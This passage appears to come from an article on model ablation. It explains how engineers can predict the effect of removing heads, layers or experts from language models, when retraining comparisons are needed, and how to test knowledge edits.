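Ablation is most useful when the planned change is the same as the ablation. For example, an engineer can predict the effect of deleting one head from a finished model, without further training, by zero-ablating that head on the kind of text the model will process. The engineer should choose the head on one set of examples and measure the effect on another, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and should test math or long answers separately if they matter.

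An engineer who wants to delete several parts can use the ranking to pick candidates, but has to ablate the chosen set together, because the effects of ablating each part alone don't sum to the effect of ablating them all. Substitutes for ablation that take less compute also need checking, since the routing statistics in the OLMoE audit didn't reliably identify the experts that mattered.

If the engineer plans to retrain, the ranking can identify parts that are risky to remove, such as the first layer of the Qwen hybrid, but it isn't enough to choose among plausible candidates. To choose, the engineer would retrain a separate copy of the model without each of a few candidates, using the intended data. They would compare the abilities that matter at more than one training length, because slow recovery looked like no recovery in Dhoka and colleagues' short runs. Deciding whether to leave a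 component out of a new model requires training models with and without it.

The direct test for editing is to make the same edit at several layers, then check whether the model gives the new answer to reworded prompts and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same.
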